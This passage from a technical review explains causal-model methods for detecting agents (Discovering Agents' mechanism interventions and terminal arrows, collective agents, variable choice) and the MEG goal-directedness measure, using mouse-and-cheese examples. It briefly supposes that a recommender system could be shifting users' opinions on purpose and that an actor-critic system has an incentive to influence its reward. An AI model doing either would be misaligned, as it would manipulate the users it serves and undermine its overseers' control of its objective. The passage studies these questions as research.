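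The important arrows run between mechanism variables. An arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ means that changing where the cheese tends to be changes the mouse's policy. This looks like causation running backwards, from an outcome to the choice that precedes it. Kenton and colleagues explain it with the example of an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. The payout rule affects the first round's reward, which affects the policy in the second round. If the modeller leaves out the first round's reward and merges the two rounds into one, this ordinary learning appears as an arrow from the payout rule to the policy.

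Causal modelling usually assumes that there are no such arrows. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, even though the altitudes differ. Policies are an exception, because an agent adjusts its policy to the other mechanisms that matter to it. The method searches for agents by looking for such exceptions.

### Algorithm 1

Kenton and colleagues split the procedure into two algorithms. In the first, the experimenter finds all the arrows and then labels some of them.

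To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter holds every other variable fixed, changes the suspected cause, and checks whether the probabilities of the suspected effect change. If they change for at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. Kenton and colleagues call this *leave-one-out* discovery, because it leaves only the suspected effect free to respond. For the mouse, it yields arrows from both $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, since changing either p or q can change the best choice.

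These arrows alone don't show what the mouse wants. It responds to the ice and to the cheese distribution, and it might value either its position or the cheese. To separate the two, the experimenter uses a *structural mechanism intervention*, a change to a variable's mechanism that stops the variable from depending on its direct causes. Setting q to ½ does this to U, because the mouse is then equally likely to find cheese on either side. The formula above then gives a success rate of ½ for every value of p, so a mouse that wants only cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. A mouse that liked being on the right would still adjust, choosing right at p = 0.75 and left at p = 0.25.

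The algorithm calls an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects. Then W matters for its own sake, and not only for what it leads to.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ once the experimenter has cut V off from everything that V directly affects. Then V was adapting for the sake of its effects.

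The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ meets both conditions. U has no effects on other variables in the graph to cut off. When p = ½, the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, so the cheese's location gives it no reason to prefer either direction. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ fails at q = ½, as just described, so the mouse values its position only as a way to get cheese.

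The requirement about V's effects excludes things that adapt without any purpose of their own. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a recommendation system chooses content to maximise predicted clicks, using a click predictor that engineers fitted to past data about users. If users' opinions shifted differently in response to content, the data would differ, and so would the predictor. But the predictor would respond to this change even if its predictions affected nothing, so its arrow isn't terminal.

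### Algorithm 2

Once the experimenter has labelled the arrows, finding the agents is mechanical. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism and a utility if one leaves it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. The result is a *game graph*, a causal graph that also shows each agent's decisions and utilities. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, which makes D a decision and U its utility. A causal chain with no arrows between mechanisms contains no agent.

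The *actor-critic* design, standard in reinforcement learning, yields two agents. An actor chooses an action, the action affects the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. A critic predicts the reward for each action. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as wanting the critic's prediction for its chosen action to be high, and the critic as wanting its predictions to match the real rewards. If the environment changes while the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor has no reason to change its policy, but the critic has a reason to change its predictions. The graph therefore has two terminal arrows, one from the predicted reward to the actor and one from the prediction error to the critic.

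A graph that leaves out the critic shows a single agent pursuing the real reward. This is one of several cases where the choice of variables changes the answer. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this coarser graph was also accurate. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved that the two graphs give the same results for the action, the state and the reward under every intervention that both can represent.

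### The correctness theorem and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two algorithms exactly recover the game graph of any system that is a game of a certain kind.

1. The decisions and utilities of each agent form one connected group, separate from those of every other agent. Each decision can affect one of its owner's utilities.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
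3. Agents break ties in a fixed way, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, or fix its value if it has none.

The core of the proof concerns a decision that can affect its owner's utility through a chain of variables. The experimenter makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so the utility equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1, and the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent chooses 0, so there must be an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy. For the mouse, this means starting with p = 1 and q = 1 and then setting q = 0. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies become equally good and the agent sticks with its usual favourite,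 so the arrow is terminal.

The assumption that agents respond optimally is the hardest for any real system to meet, and it includes the assumption that every agent learns of every intervention. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and the mouse doesn't find out, it keeps choosing right, gets the cheese 30% of the time, and behaves exactly like a mouse with a habit. The experimenter would then find no arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ and no agent. The result is the same if the mouse needs twenty runs to notice the change and the experimenter allows five. How to inform the system and how long to wait are therefore reference choices.

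Ordinary errors are less of a problem. A mouse that makes the better choice on 80% of runs goes right 80% of the time when q = 0.9 and 20% of the time when q = 0.1, a change large enough for the experimenter to notice quickly. If the mouse went from 55% to 45% instead, the experimenter would need about 450 runs at each setting for the difference to reach three standard errors. The final graph would be the same in both cases because an arrow is either present or absent, so the method finds agents but doesn't measure how strongly they pursue their goals.

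Irrational persistence is a bigger problem. Suppose the experimenter sets p to ½, so that the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up. A real mouse may well keep heading for the side where the cheese usually is. Its policy then still responds to q even though the choice has no effect, which breaks the second condition for a terminal arrow. If this happens in even one of the settings the experimenter tries, the experimenter has to remove the label, and the mouse no longer counts as an agent in the graph.

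Kenton and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee, under which the algorithm may produce false positives. They write that the algorithm will find a decision if four conditions hold: the graph includes the decision's utility or a variable on the path to it; that variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour; some available intervention would change the best policy; and the agent can respond to the intervention. The persistent mouse meets all four conditions, but the algorithm still misses it, so the weaker guarantee also relies on the agent being rational about choices that have no effect.

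The assumption about terminal arrows is that anything that passes the test for a decision is one. Unlike the other assumptions, it has little to do with how agents behave. The theorem therefore rules out false positives almost directly by assuming there are none. This is less circular than it sounds if one treats the procedure as a definition of an agent, as Kenton and colleagues do. But the theorem gives no argument to persuade a reader who doubts that everything with a terminal arrow is an agent.

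Of their assumptions, Kenton and colleagues identify the one about connected groups as ruling out interesting cases. One such case is an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without observing them directly. The human and robot share a utility, so all their decisions belong to one connected group and the algorithm reports one agent. In the other case, one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects the utilities of both. The first agent might still gain by adopting a policy that leads the second to change its policy. The theorem assumes that agents don't influence each other this way, so the algorithm classes the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

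Merging two agents with a shared utility into one can be a mistake, depending on how they choose. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two players who each pick 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if both pick 1, both receive 1 if both pick 0, and neither receives anything if they differ. If each player makes the best response to the other, they can get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by changing alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so describing the pair as one agent gives false predictions. If each player instead chooses expecting the other to adapt, they always reach 1 and 1, and the one-agent description is accurate. The variables and the utility are the same in both cases, and only the behaviour model differs. Similarly, for known games, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) treats the arrows into an agent's policy as reflecting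 assumptions about the agent's rationality.

### What the experiments require

This method needs data from interventions on the mechanisms themselves, not just a record of behaviour, so the experimenter has to know how to set and measure each mechanism. That is feasible in a simulator, where p and q are two numbers in a program. It is much harder with a firm, because nobody can set its customers' price sensitivity to an arbitrary function and then wait for the firm to adjust.

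The number of experiments also grows fast. Before the experimenter can rule out an arrow between two variables, the leave-one-out procedure requires a test at every combination of values of all the others. The mouse's graph has six variables, counting mechanisms, and thus 30 ordered pairs. If each variable had only two values, each pair would need comparisons at up to 16 combinations, for a total of up to 480. A graph with ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms could need nearly 100 million. In a forum discussion, Kenton estimated that the running time would rise with the square of the number of variables, though he said he hadn't considered it in detail. That estimate matches the growth in the number of pairs but omits the combinations tested for each pair. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster discovery algorithms exist, though they usually require further assumptions.

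*Discovering Agents* doesn't run either algorithm on data. Its experiments are thought experiments about systems whose workings are already known, though these can still be useful. For example, Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding a recommendation system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, so that it would have no incentive to shift users' opinions. The graph of mechanisms shows a gap in that argument. If the predictor comes from data about how users react, then a change in how content shifts opinions changes the predictor, and through it the system's policy. So the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way after all. The ordinary game graph doesn't show this dependence. Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, said in the forum discussion that he saw its main value as conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost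 irrelevant".

Ryan Carey, another researcher on causal models of incentives, objected there that even the conceptual gain is limited. The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but a physical system doesn't come divided this way. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that the division follows naturally from the object-level variables of a repeated game, as in the slot-machine example.

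The reply works only after the observer has decided what counts as one round. Suppose the mouse needs about twenty runs to learn where the cheese usually is. If a round is a single run, the mouse's policy changes when the cheese moves, so the mouse is an agent. If a round is a block of a hundred runs, the same mouse's policy for the block is something like "try both sides, then go where the cheese has been", which stays the same wherever the cheese is. The learning now happens inside the round, at the object level, so the mouse is a system with a frozen policy, which Kenton and colleagues generally don't count as an agent.

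### Collective agents and a simulated test

Jørgensen and colleagues changed the definition so that the observer must state a behaviour model and a utility function. A variable is an agent relative to those two choices if its mechanism always responds in a way that the behaviour model allows for that utility function. They note that every variable is then an agent relative to a constant utility function. This is the indifferent system that is also a problem in inverse reinforcement learning. To exclude empty cases, they define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

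The extra condition rules out the rock but not the click predictor, because the predictor changes with the data and, like everything else, counts as optimal under a constant utility. The original method's terminal arrows do exclude the predictor, so the newer definition is more flexible but weaker in this respect.

One of their results could help rule out agents. If no component of a system changes its mechanism in response to any other mechanism, the components together can't form a non-trivial agent in a higher-level description, provided the description keeps enough detail about what the combined variable responds to.

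Jørgensen and colleagues' closest thing to an empirical test seems to be a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens. Each citizen benefits from some pollution at home but suffers from the world total, and each country sets its pollution level by vote. They changed the citizens' preferences, computed the new pollution levels, and tested how well a model of five country-sized agents predicted them. The baseline predicted that the levels would stay the same.

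| Voting rule | Error of the agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments make honest voting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

For the rule with payments, the result already follows from algebra, because the rule maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as the model's utility function for a country.

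For the other two rules the test is weaker than it looks. The model predicts that country c will choose pollution

$$q_c=\tfrac12\alpha_c-\delta_c Q,$$

where Q is the world total, $\delta_c$ is a fixed number that reflects how much the country minds that total, and $\alpha_c$ reflects its taste for pollution. A neural network supplies $\alpha_c$, and its input is the change in preferences of every citizen in every country. Whatever levels a vote produces, setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c+\delta_c Q)$ reproduces them exactly. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any voting rule whose outcome is a predictable function of the citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behave like agents. Median voting is such a rule, and choosing a citizen at random is not.

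In this test, the countries' tastes play the same role as the utility function that rewards a twitching creature for each twitch. A stricter version would let $\alpha_c$ depend only on the preferences of country c's own citizens. Other countries could then affect c's choice only through the world total, and the model could fail if a country did not respond to that total as an agent would.

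## How the choice of variables changes which agents are found

The agents an observer finds in a causal graph can depend on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a variable counts as a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the graph. If the observer leaves out a utility, their algorithm labels its direct causes as utilities instead, and if the observer leaves out a decision, the algorithm labels the variables it directly affects as decisions. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which reprints the abstract of the paper's journal version, states that the algorithm finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

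The choice of variables changes which agents are found because the experimenter can hold fixed only the variables in the graph. Anything left out can still respond, and its response then looks like the response of a variable in the graph.

### A thermometer and its blueprint

In an example from *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint B, a workshop builds a thermometer T from it, and the reading C is either correct or not. Suppose the thermometer can have a Celsius or a Fahrenheit scale and the customers use Celsius. The experimenter can change $\tilde T$ by having the workshop reverse how it interprets blueprints, so that a Celsius drawing yields a Fahrenheit thermometer. The experimenter can change $\tilde C$ by switching the customers to Fahrenheit. A designer who knows about either change will draw a different blueprint.

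If half of the customers use each scale, both kinds of thermometer are right equally often, and the designer has no reason to care about the workshop's convention. So the designer values the thermometer only for its correct readings, and the blueprint is a decision with the correct reading as its utility. Shorter lists give other results:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
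| Blueprint, thermometer, reading | Blueprint | Reading |
| Thermometer, reading | Thermometer | Reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Thermometer | None | None |

Kenton and colleagues give the results for the first three lists. The result for the last list follows from the definition, because an arrow between mechanisms needs two variables.

Leaving out the blueprint changes the meaning of $\tilde T$. In the full graph, $\tilde T$ is the workshop's convention, which stays the same whatever scale the customers use. Without the blueprint, $\tilde T$ is how often the workshop makes each kind of thermometer, which changes with the customers' scale because the designer still responds to it. Kenton and colleagues see no contradiction, since somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer.

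They also find it reasonable to label the thermometer a utility when the graph omits the reading. But an observer who concludes that the designer simply wants a Celsius thermometer will wrongly expect more Celsius blueprints after the customers switch to Fahrenheit. The full graph predicts the change. When the goal an observer has attributed to a system seems to change with the circumstances, the graph may be missing something further downstream that the system cares about.

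The single-variable graph is an extreme case, but an ordinary graph can miss an agent too. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, describe a Mr Jones who runs a sprinkler to keep his grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a graph of the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. Abel and colleagues claim more generally that, for some systems, one plausible set of variables contains an agent and another doesn't.

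### Merging and splitting agents

The actor-critic design contains two agents if the graph includes the critic and one if it doesn't. Suppose going left earns a reward of 1, going right earns 0, and the critic has learned to predict this. The experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the critic is in the graph, the experimenter tests the actor while holding the critic's predictions fixed, so the actor keeps going left. If the critic is not in the graph, it relearns during the test, so the actor switches to the right and the experimenter concludes that the actor is pursuing the real reward.

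The level of detail also affects conclusions about incentives. Kenton and colleagues discuss a problem raised by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. One plausible-looking graph treats the critic as the only agent, with accurate predictions as its goal. A standard test for single-agent graphs then implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment or its reward, which is false. The two algorithms rule this graph out because they identify the actor as an agent too. But the standard test doesn't apply to the correct two-agent graph, and Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new concept of incentives for it. The coarser graph, with one agent pursuing the reward, is more useful for this purpose because the existing test gives the right answer when applied to it.

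In the discussion of the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton suggested merging variables when the full set would require too many experiments. He thought this might change the number of agents but not whether there were any, though he had no results to support this.

Agents can disappear when the observer chooses coarser variables. Suppose two mice start in the middle square, and one seeks cheese while the other avoids it. Each changes direction when the experimenter moves the cheese, so a detailed graph contains two agents. But suppose the observer records only how many mice go right and how many end up beside the cheese. Exactly one mouse goes right wherever the cheese is (assuming that ties don't send both mice the same way), so the coarser graph contains no agent. The theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues can rule out new agents in a coarser description, but not the loss of existing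 ones.

In the assistance game, where a robot must infer a human's preferences from what the human does, the algorithm treats the human and the robot as one agent, even though the graph includes all the game's variables. Kenton and colleagues believe the graph of mechanisms is correct and the error comes from the final step, which groups decisions by the utilities they share.

Adding one more variable would let the algorithm distinguish the robot from the human. Suppose the robot is trained on a reward signal that copies the human's satisfaction, and the observer includes both the signal and the satisfaction as variables. If the experimenter makes the signal independent of the human's satisfaction, the robot stops pursuing that satisfaction but the human still does. The algorithm then links the robot's choices to the signal and the human's choices to the satisfaction, so it correctly finds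 two agents. This works for a machine with a physical reward signal that can differ from what the human wants, but the idealised game has no such signal to add.

Kenton and colleagues suggest a different repair, based on whether the policies assigned to one agent depend on each other circularly. In the assistance game they do, because the human's best way to signal depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human signals. An agent that never forgets can settle its last choice first and work backwards, so its policies don't depend on each other in this way. However, a forgetful person who leaves herself notes is represented by the same graph as the human and the robot, so this repair would divide her into two agents.

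### Where a system begins in time

Observers also have to decide whether a system includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat or a trained policy as an agent only together with that process. For example, if somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, a finished thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

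Everitt applied this reasoning to biology when Carey asked about spinal reflexes. A reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he regarded it as inheriting its agency from evolution. He was interested in a narrower category of "proper agents" that can adapt by themselves, which would include humans but probably not quite ants. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

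The distinction depends partly on timescale. MacDermott and colleagues compare a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. An experimenter who rewires the heater will see no adaptation after an hour, but may see a new thermostat after waiting for the manufacturer's next model.

Language models complicate the rule about trained policies, because a model whose weights no longer change can still learn from its prompt. Suppose such a model controls the heater and receives a message that the heater now cools. The model may well reverse its commands. If the observer includes the message as an ordinary variable, the rule connecting messages to commands hasn't changed, and the model isn't an agent. If the observer instead treats the message as the experimenter's way of telling the system about the new heater, the policy has changed, as an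 agent's would. Abel and colleagues similarly note that, for policies in general, an observer can count any change in output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule that produces the outputs, in which case a fixed policy never adapts.

### The dispute over mechanism variables

MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent only if the causal model is drawn with mechanism variables, when the same model can also be drawn without them. In their three-variable graph of the mouse and the cheese, the algorithm finds no agent until the observer adds a mechanism for each variable. *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism, so MacDermott and colleagues consider the distinction between mechanisms and other variables arbitrary. They define their own measure on ordinary causal graphs instead.

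The objection is too strong as stated, because the algorithm's results differ partly because its inputs contain different information. The ordinary graph gives the mouse's current policy, such as moving towards the cheese with probability 0.8, but not how that policy would change if cheese became harder to get. A mouse that would relearn can therefore have the same ordinary graph as one that wouldn't. Their graphs with mechanisms differ, because an arrow into the policy records the result of an additional experiment.

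The objection is harder to answer if the observer keeps all six variables but treats the mouse's policy and the other mechanisms as ordinary variables. Each of the six then needs its own mechanism. The mechanism for the policy would be the mouse's way of learning, which may stay the same whatever the experimenter does to the cheese. If it does, the algorithm would find no agent, even though only the labels have changed. The formalism doesn't obviously rule this out, and *Agency from a Causal Perspective* even proposes mechanisms for mechanisms to represent preferences about preferences.

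Kenton and colleagues' best answer comes from repeated episodes. In their slot-machine example, the modeller merges two rounds into one. In the merged graph, the experimenter observes a mechanism in the second round only, but intervenes on it by setting it in both rounds, which gives the system a chance to learn.

This answers the objection for a system that repeats a well-defined task and learns only between rounds, as many reinforcement learning systems do in training. Once the observer has specified the round, the labels follow. But the observer still has to choose the round, which often means deciding when the system begins. A round might be one run for the mouse, one product generation for the thermostat, and one lifetime for the spinal reflex.

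The answer also assumes that policies don't change during a round. In a comment on the forum summary by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objected that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. For example, a shopper who catches a shopkeeper cheating may immediately stop buying there. To represent this, the graph would need an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism. The first algorithm doesn't allow such arrows and would return an error.

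MacDermott and colleagues avoid the mechanism labels, but their measure describes behaviour only under the conditions the observer watches it in. They concede that this is its main drawback and suggest also applying the measure to data from interventions. The observer would then have to decide whether the system gets a chance to learn about each intervention, which is much the same decision that the mechanism labels record.

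### Advice on choosing variables

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that represent things the observer cares about, because an agent could use them to influence the world or because they are valuable in themselves. The observer should know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. A variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. The observer should also make clear which variables are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues say an earlier paper by Langlois and Everitt caused some confusion by drawing a policy as if it were an ordinary variable.

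The requirement of logical independence causes a problem when agents have opposite goals. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Giving each agent its own utility variable would violate the requirement, because the value of one variable would fix the value of the other. If the observer instead uses a single variable for the number of bicycles, both agents' policies respond to its mechanism, and the original algorithm merges the two into one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by treating utilities as functions of variables instead of as variables, but the observer then has to state each agent's utility function in advance.

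The advice doesn't determine how detailed the graph should be. All four lists in the thermometer table can satisfy it, although they lead to different labels and one contains no agent. Kenton and colleagues say the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds agents, and leave a general treatment to future work. Abel and colleagues suggest, in the spirit of Dennett, that observers could choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains, but say it is unclear which principles for choosing are defensible. Judged by prediction, the full thermometer graph would be the better choice if the customers might change scales. If they never will, the graph without the reading predicts the designer's blueprints just as well.

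## Scoring behaviour against one stated utility function

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues have the observer pick a variable to treat as a decision, such as the mouse's movement, and state a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. They define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, as how much better that utility function predicts the decision than a random guess does. The result is a number, so a mouse can be slightly or strongly goal-directed. The paper also defines versions of MEG for an observer who can't name the goal.

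### The most random policy at each level of success

A utility function by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do. To cover imperfect agents, MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that some policy could achieve. For the mouse, these averages range from −1 (it never gets the cheese) to +1 (it always does). Several policies may achieve the same average, so for each average the researchers use the policy with the highest entropy (the most random one). This gives one prediction for each level of competence.

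The principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing beyond the stated constraints, justifies choosing the most random policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a second justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The maximum-entropy prediction minimises a forecaster's expected loss if an adversary can choose the true probabilities from all those that satisfy the constraints.

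The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{m}\in\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_U}\ \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{m}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_U$ is the family of predictions, D runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of actions available. The first logarithm scores the prediction and the second scores a uniform guess. $\mathbb E_\pi$ averages over outcomes under the system's actual policy, and the maximum is taken over the family, which selects the member that predicts best.

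For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies have a simple form known as softmax:

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb E[U\mid d',s])}.$$

The *rationality parameter* β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy concentrates on the best action. Unlike the epsilon-greedy model of Orseau and colleagues, this model makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. If three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and −1, then at β = 2 their probabilities are 54%, 45% and 1%, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent would be as likely to choose the third action as the second.

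For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the softmax policy heads for the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+e^{-\beta})$, which equals 0.8 when β = log 2, or about 0.69. This prediction scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 nats on average. A coin flip scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A higher β does worse: at β = 2 the model expects the mouse to succeed 98% of the time, and the mouse's errors bring the average down to −0.82. For a perfect mouse the best β is infinite, the prediction scores 0, and MEG is 0.69. (The paper labels the best prediction for the 80% mouse with an average utility of 0.8, but that is its chance of getting the cheese. Its average utility is 0.6.)

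MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. At 0.19 nats per run, ten typical runs favour the cheese hypothesis over coin-flipping by about 7 to 1, and a hundred by more than 200 million to 1. A low score therefore means that each run provides only a little evidence, though an observer can still become confident over many runs that the mouse is responding to the cheese.

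The logarithm of the softmax policy is β times the expected utility of the action, minus a term that depends only on the situation. The prediction's average score over the mouse's behaviour therefore depends on the mouse's policy only through its average utility. For example, a mouse that always gets the cheese when it is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right succeeds 80% of the time overall. Its MEG is therefore also 0.19, although an observer who knew about its weak side could predict its behaviour much better. This is reasonable for a measure of how well the goal predicts behaviour, because wanting cheese doesn't explain why the mouse is worse on one side.

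### Tasks with several decisions

Suppose the cheese is now two squares away, and the mouse has two moves. It gets a reward of 1 if both moves are towards the cheese and 0 otherwise. Neither first move earns anything immediately, so a softmax over immediate rewards would assign them equal probability. The model must also include the later reward that each first move makes possible.

*Soft value iteration* does this by working backwards from the last decision. At each earlier step t it gives action d in state s the value

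$$Q_t(d\mid s)=\mathbb E\left[U_t+\frac1\beta\log\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(d'\mid s')\big)\ \Big|\ d,s\right],$$

where $U_t$ is the utility received at that step and s′ is the next state. The policy is then a softmax of β times these values. Gleave and Toyer describe the procedure as ordinary value iteration with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. An ordinary planner values a state by its best action, while the soft version also gives some weight to the others, because the modelled agent will sometimes take them.

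In the two-move task, the second move is worth 1 or 0 if the first was correct, and 0 if it was wrong. Summing the exponentials over the second moves gives $e^\beta+1$ after a correct first move and 2 after a wrong one. The model's first move is therefore correct with probability $(e^\beta+1)/(e^\beta+3)$, and its second, after a correct first, with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+1)$. It gets the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)$. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, β is log 12, which gives an 87% chance that the first move is correct and a 92% chance that the second is correct if the first was. This mouse has a MEG of 0.67, compared with 0.19 for the equally successful mouse in the one-move task. A random mouse would succeed only a quarter of the time here, so 80% success is stronger evidence of goal-directedness.

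MacDermott and colleagues prove that this form gives the unique maximum-entropy policy for each attainable average utility in any *Markov decision process*, a task in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. They measure randomness by *causal entropy*, which counts only how unpredictable each action is given what the agent knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of whole trajectories would also include the environment's randomness, so maximising it would bias the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

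The remaining job is to find the best β. The slope of the prediction's score with respect to β is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[U],$$

the system's average utility minus the model's. If the system does better than the model, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers it. After each step it runs soft value iteration again. For the one-move 80% mouse, starting from β = 0 with a step size of 1, the first three values are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, on the way to 0.69. The score is a concave function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower peak. If the system is perfect, β keeps growing and the score approaches its limit without reaching it.

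The algorithm needs no explicit causal graph, but someone must be able to run the model's policies in the environment to measure their utility. A record of the system's behaviour can be used in place of its policy. MacDermott and colleagues call the resulting estimate unbiased. This is true for any fixed β, but not when the observer chooses β to fit the same record. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but it usually won't head for the cheese on exactly five of ten runs, and any other count gives a positive estimate. The estimate from ten runs averages about 0.05 nats, which is about a quarter of the 80% mouse's score. The bias shrinks as the record grows.

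### Units, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties they consider essential. The first is that replacing U with aU + b, for any nonzero a, leaves the score unchanged. Policies with equal average utility before the change still have equal average utility after it, so the most random policy at each level of average utility stays the same, and so does the family of predictions.

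This property is the measure's main advance over the method it adapts, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced. In that method, the analyst chooses features, such as how often the mouse gets the cheese and how far it walks, and finds the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average on each. The solution is again a softmax, and its weights on the features are the inferred reward function. Because the method fits these weights to the behaviour, they also determine how strongly the policy favours good actions.

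If the observer already has a utility function and puts it directly into the softmax, with no β to adjust, the score depends on the scale of the utilities. For a perfect mouse, the prediction scores −0.13 with rewards of ±1 and −0.018 with rewards of ±2, so doubling the utilities makes the mouse seem more goal-directed though its behaviour is the same. (The paper gives these figures next to the 80% mouse's score, but they belong to the perfect mouse.) For the 80% mouse, the same change lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin flip. Under MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β and changes nothing else.

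The original justification for plugging in the utility function also doesn't apply if the function isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge this for non-linear rewards, though they say the method still seems to work well in practice. MEG avoids the problem by constraining only the average utility, so the utility function can have any shape.

Second, MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log |dom(D)| over all decisions. It can't fall below 0 because the uniform policy is always one of the candidate predictions. It reaches the upper bound if exactly one policy is optimal and the system follows it. With four actions and a single best one, a perfect system scores log 4 ≈ 1.39. If two of the actions are equally good, the model splits its prediction between them, and a perfect system scores log 4 − log 2 ≈ 0.69, even if it always picks the same one. Longer tasks have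 higher upper bounds, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. For example, the two-move mouse that fails one time in five scores almost as much as the one-move mouse that never fails.

The third property is that a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then earns the same average utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. The prediction is therefore identical to the baseline and can't improve on it.

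### Seeking and avoiding

The first property allows a to be negative, so negating a utility function doesn't change the score either. A mouse that heads away from the cheese 80% of the time has a best β of −log 2 and a MEG of 0.19. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it.

The match is exact only when failing is as hard as succeeding. In the two-move task, one of the four routes leads to the cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1.39, while one that never does scores log(4/3), or 0.29, because a random mouse would also miss it most of the time.

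For readers who want avoidance to count as negative, MacDermott and colleagues suggest multiplying MEG by the sign of $\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\mathbb E_{\text{unif}}[U]$, which is the system's average utility minus that of a random policy. The 80% avoider then scores −0.19. Reporting β with the unsigned score gives the same information, since β is negative in exactly the same cases. The later paper *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that is signed by design and assigns negative values to performance below chance.

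### A uniform guess as the only rival

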